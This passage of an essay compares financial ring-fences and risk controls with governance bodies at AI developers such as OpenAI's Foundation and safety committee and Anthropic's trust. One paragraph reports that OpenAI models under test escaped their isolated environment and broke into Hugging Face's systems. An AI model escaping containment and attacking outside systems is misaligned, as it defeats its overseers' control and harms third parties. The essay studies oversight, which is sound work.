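In August 2007, when the market for mortgage-backed securities froze, the Federal Reserve Board let Citigroup, Bank of America and JPMorgan each lend up to $25 billion from its bank to its securities firm. A bank with $90 billion of capital could normally have lent such an affiliate only $9 billion. Deutsche Bank, Barclays and Royal Bank of Scotland soon received similar exemptions for their American branches, which brought the total allowed to $118 billion, though the banks may have lent less. The Board required collateral worth more than the loans and revalued daily. But Omarova points out that the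 collateral included the securities that had become hard to sell, so this condition gave less protection than it appeared to.

The Board granted more exemptions as the crisis grew. In 2008 it let JPMorgan's bank provide loans and guarantees worth up to half the bank's capital to support the businesses of Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank that JPMorgan was buying. After regulators accused Wachovia's securities firms of misrepresenting the risks of some investments, the firms agreed to buy them back from customers. The Board let Wachovia's bank take up to $7 billion of these investments, so an insured bank helped to pay for its affiliates' settlement.

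The exemptions for GMAC, which financed purchases of General Motors cars, went beyond the financial industry. In December 2008 the Board allowed GMAC's bank to exceed the usual limit on loans to car buyers, provided that GMAC guaranteed it against losses and pledged collateral worth 10% of the loans. In May 2009 the Board extended the exemption to loans to dealers and dropped the collateral requirement, reasoning that GMAC could honour its guarantee because the Treasury was putting more money into it. The guarantee now depended on taxpayers, and the exemption had no end date.

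Omarova argues that the Board in effect dismantled Section 23A during the crisis because it feared that the financial system would collapse. She accepts that this may have been justified or even unavoidable, but she worries that financial groups that expect regulators to lift the limits in every crisis will have less reason to avoid risks in good times.

Congress responded in 2010 by giving another agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), 60 days to block any exemption that endangers the deposit insurance fund. Omarova doubts this will make much difference in a crisis, when every agency will fear the same collapse. The FDIC had agreed to most, if not all, of the earlier exemptions.

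### HSBC and SVB UK

The British authorities relaxed their own ring-fencing rules in March 2023 to complete the weekend sale of Silicon Valley Bank's British arm, SVB UK, to HSBC's ring-fenced bank. SVB UK needed cash, but a ring-fenced bank could fund another financial institution in its group only on arm's-length terms. The Treasury removed that condition for HSBC's funding of SVB UK. According to HM Treasury's *The Amendments of the Law (Resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited)* (2023), ministers made the order at 7.36 on the Monday morning, it took effect at 8.00, and Parliament received it at 3.30 that afternoon. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Amendments of the Law* (2023) called the change critical to the sale and gave urgency as the reason for not consulting anybody.

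HSBC soon provided about £2 billion. The Treasury minister Baroness Penn told the House of Lords that the exemption was permanent and that there was no limit on the funding, according to Parallel Parliament's *Amendments of the Law (Resolution of Silicon Valley Bank UK Limited) Order* (2023). A second order in June exempted SVB UK itself from the ring-fencing rules for as long as it met conditions described in HM Treasury's second *Explanatory Memorandum to the Amendments of the Law* (2023). SVB UK had to stay below the regime's threshold for core deposits and keep to business similar to what it already did, and HSBC could not transfer other kinds of business into it.

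Two members of the Lords who disagreed about ring-fencing objected to the permanent exemption. Baroness Noakes, who disliked the regime, thought it unfair that one bank could use cheap retail deposits in a way its competitors could not. Baroness Kramer, who supported the regime, could accept a brief exemption in an emergency. But she pointed out that SVB UK lent to venture capital funds, which a ring-fenced bank may not normally do, and that HSBC could now send it unlimited money from its ring-fenced bank (Parallel Parliament). Sir John Vickers, whose commission designed the ring-fence, also raised concerns (Bloomberg Law, *UK Bank Rules Architect Says SVB Rescue Punches Hole in System*, 2023).

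Noakes also asked why HSBC had not bought SVB UK through a company outside the fence, which she believed would have needed no special law. Penn replied that this was HSBC's commercial decision and that, according to the head of the Prudential Regulation Authority, HSBC would go ahead only if it could keep SVB UK as one business under its ring-fenced bank. HSBC could set terms that lasted much longer than the emergency because the authorities had one weekend to complete a sale.

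The precedent is more worrying than the danger to HSBC's depositors, which was small. SVB UK had assets of about £9 billion, while the whole HSBC group had about $3 trillion, and the regulator kept its other powers over both banks.

### Whether an opened fence has failed

Defenders of these decisions can reply that a fence may already have helped by the time the authorities make an exception to it. Rules that keep cash and capital inside a bank make it more likely to have some to spare for a rescue, and HSBC's ring-fenced bank could provide £2 billion to SVB UK at once. Penn argued that Parliament had given the Treasury its emergency powers for exactly such situations. Omarova is critical of the Federal Reserve but accepts that strict limits on exemptions could do harm if they stopped regulators from containing a crisis.

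Duncan and Nolan count SVB UK as a success for separation, because it was distinct enough that the authorities could transfer it over a weekend while customers kept their banking services. Like the sale of Banco Popular, the transfer is better evidence for a clean structure than for a legal fence. They also describe the change to HSBC's rules as temporary, which is wrong according to the minister who defended it.

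The reply is convincing if the protected function stays sound and the fence closes again afterwards. The Federal Reserve ended the six securities-lending exemptions of 2007, which had a combined capacity of $118 billion, in March 2010, when its emergency lending to banks returned to normal. HSBC's exemption involved far less money but has no end date. The reply is weaker where opening the fence causes the harm the fence was built to prevent. The American exemptions deliberately exposed insured banks to their affiliates' risks, though the alternative might have been worse for those banks too.

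An AI developer that set aside money for safety work could face a similar request during a cash crisis. If the executives who wanted to spend the money could also declare the emergency, the fund would give safety work very little protection. An outside trustee could release some of the money to keep the company alive, but set a limit and a date for repayment.

### MF Global and its customers' money

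American futures brokers must keep their customers' money separate from their own. MF Global, a large broker, had bet about $6.3 billion on the bonds of troubled European governments. As lenders and trading partners demanded more cash in October 2011, the firm used customers' money to meet its own obligations. It filed for bankruptcy on 31 October, and the trustee for its brokerage later put the shortfall in customers' money at about $1.6 billion.

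The fence was a set of separate customer accounts inside a company that also traded for itself. The firm kept some of its own money in these accounts as a cushion, and its treasury staff routinely borrowed from this cushion during the day and repaid it by evening. Any borrowing beyond the cushion used customers' money. In its last week, the firm borrowed more than the cushion and could not pay it back.

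After MF Global transferred $175 million to cover an overdraft in London, JPMorgan asked it to sign a letter confirming that it had followed the rules on customers' money. Nobody signed, but the money had already moved. Regulators received reports on the accounts only afterwards.

Customers eventually recovered their money, though some of it took more than two years. Corzine denied ordering any misuse. He settled with the CFTC in 2017 for a $5 million penalty and faced no criminal charges.

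The same agency supervised LedgerX and required it to separate customers' money, but LedgerX was a distinct company that ran an exchange and had no large bets of its own to fund. At MF Global, the people who needed cash could take the protected money by issuing a payment instruction. After 2011, regulators required a senior manager to approve large withdrawals from the cushion in advance, and gained direct access to the account balances. Both measures address this weakness better than another rule against taking the money would have.

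### General Growth Properties and its independent managers

General Growth Properties owned more than 200 American shopping malls and owed about $27 billion when it filed for bankruptcy in April 2009. It held many of the malls in separate companies, each with its own mortgage. Lenders had accepted these companies as bankruptcy-remote, partly because each needed the consent of independent managers to file.

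But the parent could replace the managers. Shortly before the filing, it dismissed independent managers of many of these companies and appointed new ones, who agreed to the bankruptcy. Some of the old managers learned of their dismissal only later. More than 160 of the group's property companies filed, including some that were solvent and earning enough to pay their debts.

Several lenders asked the court to dismiss these cases, but Judge Allan Gropper refused in August 2009. The companies' documents allowed the replacements, and the managers had duties to the companies and their shareholder as well as to creditors. The managers could therefore consider the interests of the whole group, which could not refinance its mortgages while credit markets were closed. Gropper said lenders were mistaken if they believed that an independent manager's only job was to vote against bankruptcy.

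The fence partly held, protecting the lenders' priority better than it protected them from delay. The court kept each company's assets and debts separate, and lenders kept their claims on the malls, although cash from the malls could go to the rest of the group if the lenders got some protection in return. Most mortgage lenders eventually received what they were owed, but later than agreed.

Under Oncor's conditions, the group was to seek promises from new lenders not to force the network company into bankruptcy. Such promises would have been useless at General Growth, where the owner chose to file for bankruptcy. Lenders to similar companies later asked for advance notice before an owner replaced an independent manager, and for limits on the reasons for dismissal. These terms would make a surprise replacement harder, but the owner would usually still choose the successor.

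### Risk staff at HBOS and Wells Fargo

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS until the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, removed him in 2004. Moore told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of control. Crosby replaced Moore with a sales manager who, according to Moore, had no experience of managing risk. HBOS denied that Moore lost the job for raising concerns, and an investigation by the accounting firm KPMG supported the bank. Moore objected that KPMG was also the bank's auditor.

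HBOS had to be rescued in 2008. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, which examined the failure in 2013, found that the bank's risk department had low status, and that successive heads of risk lacked expertise in risk management and knew their chances of promotion lay elsewhere in the bank. These findings support Moore's account, but they do not prove that keeping him would have saved HBOS. His work concentrated on compliance and sales to ordinary customers, while the largest losses, about £25 billion, came from loans to companies.

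At Wells Fargo, staff in the retail business opened perhaps as many as 3.5 million accounts without customers' permission to meet sales targets. The bank paid $185 million in fines in September 2016, and its independent directors published an investigation in April 2017. They found that the retail division's senior risk officer reported mainly to the head of that division, who had built the sales system. The bank's chief risk officer had little authority over the division and relied on persuasion.

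This arrangement also affected what the board knew. In 2015 managers told directors that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees for improper sales, when it had dismissed thousands over several years. The directors recommended moving risk staff out of the divisions, a change the bank had begun to make.

The directors were investigating a scandal that had happened under their own supervision, and they blamed executives much more than themselves. The Federal Reserve judged the board more harshly in 2018, criticising its oversight and stopping the bank from growing until its governance improved. The head of the retail division also declined to be interviewed for the directors' investigation. But the finding about reporting lines rests on documents and many interviews, and it agrees with the weak statistical evidence that risk officers do better when they report to the board.

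Neither bank had a fence like Oncor's around its risk staff, and neither did MF Global. Several months before it failed, MF Global replaced a chief risk officer who had objected to the size of its European bets.

### Who held the power to open each fence

| Case | What the fence or control protected | Who could open or overrule it | What happened | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncor, 2014 | An electricity network's cash and assets | The Texas regulator | It stayed out of its parent's bankruptcy | Independent directors, separate debt, steady income and a regulator that kept the rules in place |
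| LedgerX, 2022 | Customers' money | The CFTC | It stayed solvent when FTX collapsed | Outside custodians, full collateral and no bets of its own |
| Section 23A, 2007–2009 | Insured American banks | The Federal Reserve | Banks could lend far more to affiliates | Fear of a wider collapse |
| HSBC and SVB UK, 2023 | British retail deposits | The Treasury | HSBC received a permanent exemption | A weekend deadline and a buyer that could set terms |
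| MF Global, 2011 | Customers' money | In practice, the firm's own staff | A shortfall of about $1.6 billion | Customers' money and trading in one company |
| General Growth, 2009 | Separate malls and their lenders | The parent, by replacing managers | Solvent companies entered bankruptcy, but their assets stayed separate | The owner's power of appointment |
| HBOS, 2004 | The judgement of risk staff | The chief executive | The head of regulatory risk lost his job | Low status and no protection from dismissal |
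| Wells Fargo, until 2016 | The judgement of risk staff | The head of the retail business | Misconduct continued for years | Risk staff answered to the business they checked |

The fences held where a company outside the group's control had custody of the protected money, or where the group needed a regulator's consent to change the rules. Where insiders could move the money or replace the person whose consent they needed, the fences were much weaker than they looked on paper. The power to appoint and dismiss decided the outcome at General Growth and HBOS, and again when OpenAI's board and chief executive fought for control in 2023.

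Outside control does not always keep a fence closed, since the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were outsiders and still opened the fences they controlled. But they did so for public reasons and had to explain themselves publicly, whereas an executive who replaces a risk officer may never have to give the true reason.

The successful cases also concern the failure of a corporate group. Oncor and LedgerX kept their money safe from an insolvent owner, but nobody tested whether they could protect an employee who wanted to delay a profitable product. HBOS and Wells Fargo faced commercial pressure with very weak protection against it, so they show the problem but not that a stronger fence would have solved it. The separation of stock analysts from investment bankers after 2003 is still better evidence on that question.

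### How famous cases can mislead

People remember these cases because something went badly wrong at the same firm. Suppose 100 banks dismiss an awkward risk officer, another 100 keep theirs, and five banks in each group later collapse for unrelated reasons. Inquiries would find five dismissed officers whose warnings now looked wise. Few people would hear of the other 95 dismissals, or ask about the five banks that collapsed with their risk officers still in place. Dismissals would therefore appear to cause failures, even though 5% of banks failed in both groups.

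Successful resistance is even harder to see, because a director who quietly refuses a parent's request for a loan causes no scandal. Omarova notes that American bank regulators do not usually publish their refusals, and that a bank which senses reluctance will normally not make a formal request. The letters she studied therefore show how often the Federal Reserve granted exemptions from Section 23A, but not how often it refused or discouraged them. She accepts that the section may have prevented many risky deals that nobody recorded.

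The fences that held also protected businesses unusually suited to ring-fencing. Oncor had millions of customers who could not switch to another network, and LedgerX required its customers to put up enough money in advance to cover any losses. A safety team has no comparable income, so it would be less likely to survive its parent's bankruptcy, even under identical rules. A fairer test for companies that earn their own money would take every ring-fenced utility whose parent failed, including the obscure ones, and count how many stayed out of bankruptcy.

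We cannot estimate how often fences work from eight selected cases, but a single case can disprove the claim that a particular safeguard is sufficient. General Growth's lenders had relied on a rule that independent managers must consent to bankruptcy. The owner's ability to replace those managers showed that such a rule does not bind an owner who also controls the appointments.

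## Boards, trusts and foundations at AI developers

A governance body at an AI developer has a stronger legal position than General Growth's independent managers did, because it can often appoint or dismiss the people who run the company. But executives control the company's staff, computers and income, so executives, employees and investors may be able to defeat the body without any legal right to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have set up such bodies. DeepMind's founders asked Google for one but did not get it.

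### OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would keep anything above that.

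The nonprofit's directors controlled this subsidiary. They chose their own successors, could dismiss the chief executive, and had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on the board.

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, because they believed he was "not consistently candid" with them. Microsoft soon offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who followed. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Gioino 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). By late Tuesday the directors had agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board, and the fourth, Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the website Quora, stayed.

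The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it did not control what the company needed to keep going. Microsoft supplied the computers. The employees knew how to build the models, and many held a financial stake that would have lost much of its value. Insisting on the dismissal could therefore have defeated its purpose. If the employees had left for Microsoft, the directors would have been in charge of a company that could barely operate, and the employees would have done the same work with no nonprofit overseeing them.

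The directors also handled the dismissal badly. They gave employees and investors little explanation and had no permanent successor ready. A board that had published its evidence, recruited a successor in advance and secured a contract for computing power might have upheld its decision. The crisis shows that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is not always enough to keep him from returning, but one case can't show how much difference better preparation would have made.

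### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, but first it needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Under Delaware law, the attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets held in that state. Jennings began a review in October 2024 and worked with Bonta. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control.

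In October 2025 OpenAI turned its capped-profit business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit, and removed the cap. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, on conditions described in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) and *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025).

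Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, but somebody else may be able to as well, because the word "sole" in the Californian agreement applies only to the power to appoint. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or create new shares that carry a vote on directors.

The most unusual condition is that, on safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is a stronger guard against commercial pressure than anything in the British ring-fence.

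A director's duty to the mission is also much harder to enforce than a bank's ring-fence. If a ring-fenced bank lends to its sister company at half the market rate, a regulator can see the breach in the accounts. Suppose an OpenAI director votes to release a model now, although the testers want two more weeks. The director can defend the vote on mission grounds by arguing that delay would help a less careful competitor. A director who cared only about revenue would cast the same vote and could give the same explanation.

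The other conditions are easier to compare with the British rules.

| Subject | British ring-fenced bank | OpenAI since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between boards | At most a third of directors may come from the rest of the group | At least two Foundation directors must stay off the company's board |
| Who counts as independent | The regulator sets the tests, which exclude recent business partners | The company's own board decides |
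| Services from the group | Only from dedicated service companies or from inside the fence | The company must provide staff and technology free of charge, and the Foundation's view prevails in a dispute |
| Changing the arrangement | Parliament, the Treasury or the regulator must act | The Foundation's board can agree to major changes after giving California 21 days' notice |

The rule on services is better for the Foundation than most contracts would be, because the Foundation's own board makes the final decision on what it reasonably needs. The rules on directors are weaker than the British ones. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Both run companies that are large enough customers to be profiled on OpenAI's website, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that had criticised the restructuring. A British regulator might well treat that as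 a material business relationship and refuse to count them as independent.

The Foundation's board may also give up the special shares through which it controls the company. Since most of its members also sit on the company's board, the people the Foundation is meant to supervise have a large say in whether that supervision continues. Notice to California is useful because the attorney general can investigate and go to court, but it is a weaker safeguard than the Texas regulator's power to block a purchase of Oncor by refusing consent.

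Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, told Gioino that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the conditions if those conditions hurt its share price in a public offering. OpenAI cannot end the Californian agreement without the attorney general's written consent, so the barrier's strength depends partly on who holds that elected office.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI turned its Safety and Security Committee into an independent committee of the board in September 2024. It named Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The other three members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone, and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel. The committee still had four members when Fortune (2025) published an interview with Kolter shortly after OpenAI's restructuring.

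Under the 2025 conditions, the committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The company also had to sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract, so outsiders don't know which decisions it covers.

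Kolter, the chair, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. This only partly solves the problem that Wells Fargo's directors had when managers gave them incomplete figures, because Kolter still sees only what the executives decide to give the board.

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed a fifth member, Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center. He joined the Foundation's board but is a non-voting observer on the company's board. Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of models.

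His appointment came about seven weeks before the deadline for a second director who serves only the Foundation. It seems to satisfy Delaware, which asked for at least two such directors, but the Californian text calls for a "current" Foundation director, in addition to Kolter, to serve only there. Read literally, that would require a member of the 2025 board to give up a seat at the company.

When OpenAI announced the restructuring, one critic, Robert Weissman, called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)). Better evidence came in May 2026, from the trial of a lawsuit that Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, had brought against the company. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May. During the trial, Kolter testified that the committee had formally asked twice for models to be delayed.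 He said it had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review, and that nobody had resisted.

Kolter testified under oath, but he was describing his own committee. OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what the delays cost. The lack of resistance may mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has asked only for short delays that cost little.

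### What the committee can find out

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff of its own to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety".

The Foundation could demand staff from the company under the services agreement, but these employees would expect to return to the company and might hesitate to embarrass their future managers. A few permanent analysts hired and paid by the Foundation would be more independent. Their cost would be trivial compared with the $1 billion that, as of March 2026, the Foundation planned to spend on its charitable work within a year.

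In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that there was no need to stop them. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. OpenAI took about a week after the attack on Hugging Face to realise that its own models were responsible.

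OpenAI had not released these models, so the power to halt a release would not have prevented the attack. The committee's wider power to require safeguards during development might have prevented it, if somebody had told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has given the committee oversight of the investigation but has not disclosed what the committee knew beforehand.

Shortly before Christiano's appointment, the coalition Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 conditions. It rated 13 as met or presumably met and three as possibly broken: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the duty to give the Foundation enough resources, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors on the company's board. The coalition's members are advocates, and their doubts about the safety rule rest mainly on incidents such as the one at Hugging Face,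 which could also have been honest mistakes. But "presumably met" often means only that outsiders cannot check compliance.

### Anthropic's trust and the founders' share

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, after it had raised money from investors. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, would elect one of the five directors at first and three later.

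Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, describes a more complicated arrangement with five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on most matters, including directors the trust does not choose | None |
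| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

If Anthropic's seven founders agree among themselves, they win every ordinary vote even if all the other shareholders oppose them. If most of them cannot agree, their share of the vote splits in the same proportions as the public's votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). They lose this share once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days.

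Each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Anthropic has put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into a fund for public benefit, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The seven founders together therefore own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave the seven with about 2% of the company and still 50.1% of the votes.

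This arrangement gives the founders strong protection against commercial pressure from outside shareholders. A fund manager who thinks that Anthropic spends too much on safety can sell the shares or complain, but can't vote the directors out. The arrangement offers much less protection against commercial pressure from the executives, because two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are the chief executive and the president. Giving away most of their shares would weaken their personal interest in the share price, but they would still have to win customers and pay for computing power.

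The trust is meant to restrain the executives. It has five seats, four of which were filled at the time of the filing. The chair is Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and the other trustees are Richard Fontaine of the Center for a New American Security, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so the executives cannot simply appoint friendlier ones.

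But the trust's share lets it vote only on directors. To stop a release, the trustees would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected. These directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. On paper, OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on safety questions.

The trust can also lose its majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reported that the board had seven seats in early October. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and preferred shareholders had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had filled three of its four seats, with Reed Hastings of Netflix, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. If the trust's three directors had voted against the other three, the chief executive would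 have broken the tie. The trust therefore needed to fill its last seat to have a working majority, though Anthropic may change the tie-break rule when it sells its shares.

### Who can overrule the trust

The trust's designers called for a way to correct it if it went wrong. Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Fried thinks this power makes the trust workable. In Fried's view, trustees who know that investors can remove them will push the company in their own preferred direction but "back off" if investors strongly object.

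If Fried is right, the trust is useful for small and medium-sized disagreements but least able to resist when a safety measure threatens a large part of the company's value, which may be when resistance matters most.

The rules are also hard to check. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation contained no procedure for shareholders to override the trust, as loops noted, so any such procedure must be in the trust agreement, which the company has not published. Outsiders therefore could not tell how large a majority an override required or what information the company owed the trustees.

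In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Outside investors, whom Fried expected to keep the trustees in check, would need the founders' agreement in any ordinary vote.

Founders and employees are an uncomfortable choice for this power because employees who own shares worth millions of dollars are hardly neutral about a decision that would cut the company's revenue. They also resemble the coalition that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, when the chief executive and nearly all the staff opposed the directors. That coalition had to threaten to leave, whereas Anthropic's founders and employees would have a legal procedure. A defender could reasonably say that this is safer, since a formal vote is more orderly than a mass resignation, and that Anthropic's employees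 may care more about safety than its investors do.

There is no publicly known case of Anthropic's trust opposing the founders. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left, but considers it a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. The trustees' and directors' backgrounds support this view of its role. They know a great deal about health, finance, national security and business, but none is mainly known for work on AI alignment. They would need independent technical advice to challenge the company's account of a model.

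### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders tried to obtain a separate governance body after they had sold the company. Google bought the London laboratory in 2014 and agreed to create an ethics board, but neither company made its members public. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that the talks had failed. The founders had considered the kind of legal structure that nonprofits use, because they believed that no single corporation should control very powerful AI.

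Parmy Olson, the journalist who wrote that report, later gave a longer account in her book *Supremacy* (2024). It describes a plan for a "global interest company" that would have had public purposes and kept close links with Google. Both accounts rely heavily on people who knew about the talks, and Google has not published the terms it considered.

DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. Google owned the shares, appointed the directors, and supplied the money and computers. DeepMind had made large losses for years, and in 2019 its parent cancelled about £1.1 billion of its debt. Google could therefore keep the existing arrangement simply by refusing to agree to a new one. In 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, in charge of the combined laboratory.

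Hassabis gained influence as a result, but formal independence became less likely. Such influence can protect safety work as long as the person stays and the parent agrees, just as a respected risk officer may protect a bank without special powers. But it would not bind Hassabis's successor, and it gives outsiders nothing to enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted their structures before they needed most of their capital, when investors had to accept the structure to get a share of the company.

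### Whether such bodies can restrain the profit motive

In *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), published shortly after the OpenAI crisis, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School recognised that OpenAI's nonprofit and Anthropic's trust were unusual attempts to free a company's leadership from the pressure for profit and to limit the chief executive's power. But he doubted that they could restrain the profit motive. According to Board Agenda, he concluded that even creative designs cannot be "a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks".

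The events at OpenAI suggest how commercial interests can constrain a board that has no duty to pursue profit. Developing advanced AI requires enormous sums of money, so the company seeks investors who expect a return. It pays staff partly in shares, which gives them the same interest, and rents computers from suppliers who may also be investors. Even if the directors have no financial interest in the company, everyone whose cooperation they need has a reason to oppose a costly decision.

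Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, add that guardians who appoint themselves and can override investors may damage their own cause. Their example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 these directors refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli partner. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and seven American states sold investments in Unilever worth almost $1 billion in total. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated from its ice cream business.

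The directors were thus left with a permanent version of the arrangement they had tried to end. Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI, where Altman kept his job and the directors most concerned about safety lost theirs. But these are only two cases, and both became famous because the guardians lost. A trust that quietly persuaded executives to spend another month on testing would attract no attention, so Fried's argument would leave it out.

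OpenAI's committee may be such a case. Kolter says it has delayed model releases and kept its authority. His account is good evidence against the claim that these bodies never affect commercial decisions, but not against the claim that they will lose the disputes with the most money at stake.

The two kinds of evidence are consistent if opponents compare what a decision costs them with what it would cost to remove the body that made it. Suppose that forcing out a safety committee would cost a company $1 billion in lawsuits, lost customers and departing staff. The executives would probably accept a delay to a model that cost $50 million in sales, but they would have a strong reason to fight one that cost $5 billion. Altman's dismissal resembled the larger delay, because it threatened losses greater than the cost of removing the directors responsible, which turned out to be low.

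On this view, designers should make a governance body harder to remove. Published reasons, guaranteed computing power and a prepared successor would have helped OpenAI's directors. Caputo's proposal to protect safety staff from dismissal would also help, because a board can't defend its decisions unless staff are willing to give it the facts.

Involving public officials has been the most effective measure so far. OpenAI's executives wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and investors would have benefited, but the company gave up the plan because two attorneys general could have challenged it. Among AI developers, this case is the best evidence against Tallarita's argument. It also supports part of that argument, because the private structure survived with the help of public authority. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help during a transition, before governments take on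 the task.

Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general represents the beneficiaries of its mission in the way one would for a charity. If the founders and employees agreed to change Anthropic's trust, the trustees might go to court, but no official would necessarily have to approve the change.

### If the company runs out of money

None of these bodies has the protection against group failure that a ring-fenced bank has. The OpenAI Foundation is a separate corporation and could survive the company's insolvency. But its main asset is its stake in the company. Not For Private Gain valued that stake at close to $200 billion, and most or all of that value could disappear in the same week as the insolvency. The foundation's right to free staff, computing and models would become a claim against a company that could no longer provide them.

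The Foundation's approval rights would be most useful before bankruptcy. If the company were short of cash and wanted to sell its main assets to a careless buyer, the Foundation could refuse. In bankruptcy, a judge and the creditors would have much more influence over the sale, and a refusal that reduced the price would cost the creditors money.

Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand at the time of its filing, but its commitments to buy computing power came to about $800 billion, by Mowshowitz's reckoning. A sharp fall in demand for AI could therefore endanger even a company with a great deal of cash, although the figures do not mean that Anthropic is close to failure, since the payments are spread over several years and it expects large revenues in the meantime. The trust's single share carries no claim on the company's money, and the fund for public benefit holds Anthropic's own shares,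 which would lose value if demand fell sharply.

DeepMind has no separate body to protect it from Google's wishes, but Google's other businesses can pay for its work through a bad year for AI. The Independent Commission on Banking made a similar argument for leaving retail banks inside their groups.

A governance body could prepare for the company's failure fairly cheaply. It would need enough cash, held outside the company and beyond the reach of its creditors, to pay lawyers and technical advisers while a court decided who should get the models. The OpenAI Foundation can probably afford this already if it holds some assets other than OpenAI shares. Anthropic's trustees would need the company to provide the money while it still has plenty.

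## Safety teams: authority, money and reporting lines

The directors and trustees of an AI developer do not test models themselves. They rely on a safety team to find dangers and on executives to pass on what it finds. How well a safety team can withstand commercial pressure therefore depends on who hears its advice, who can overrule it, and who pays and dismisses its staff.

### From a test to a release decision

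OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development.

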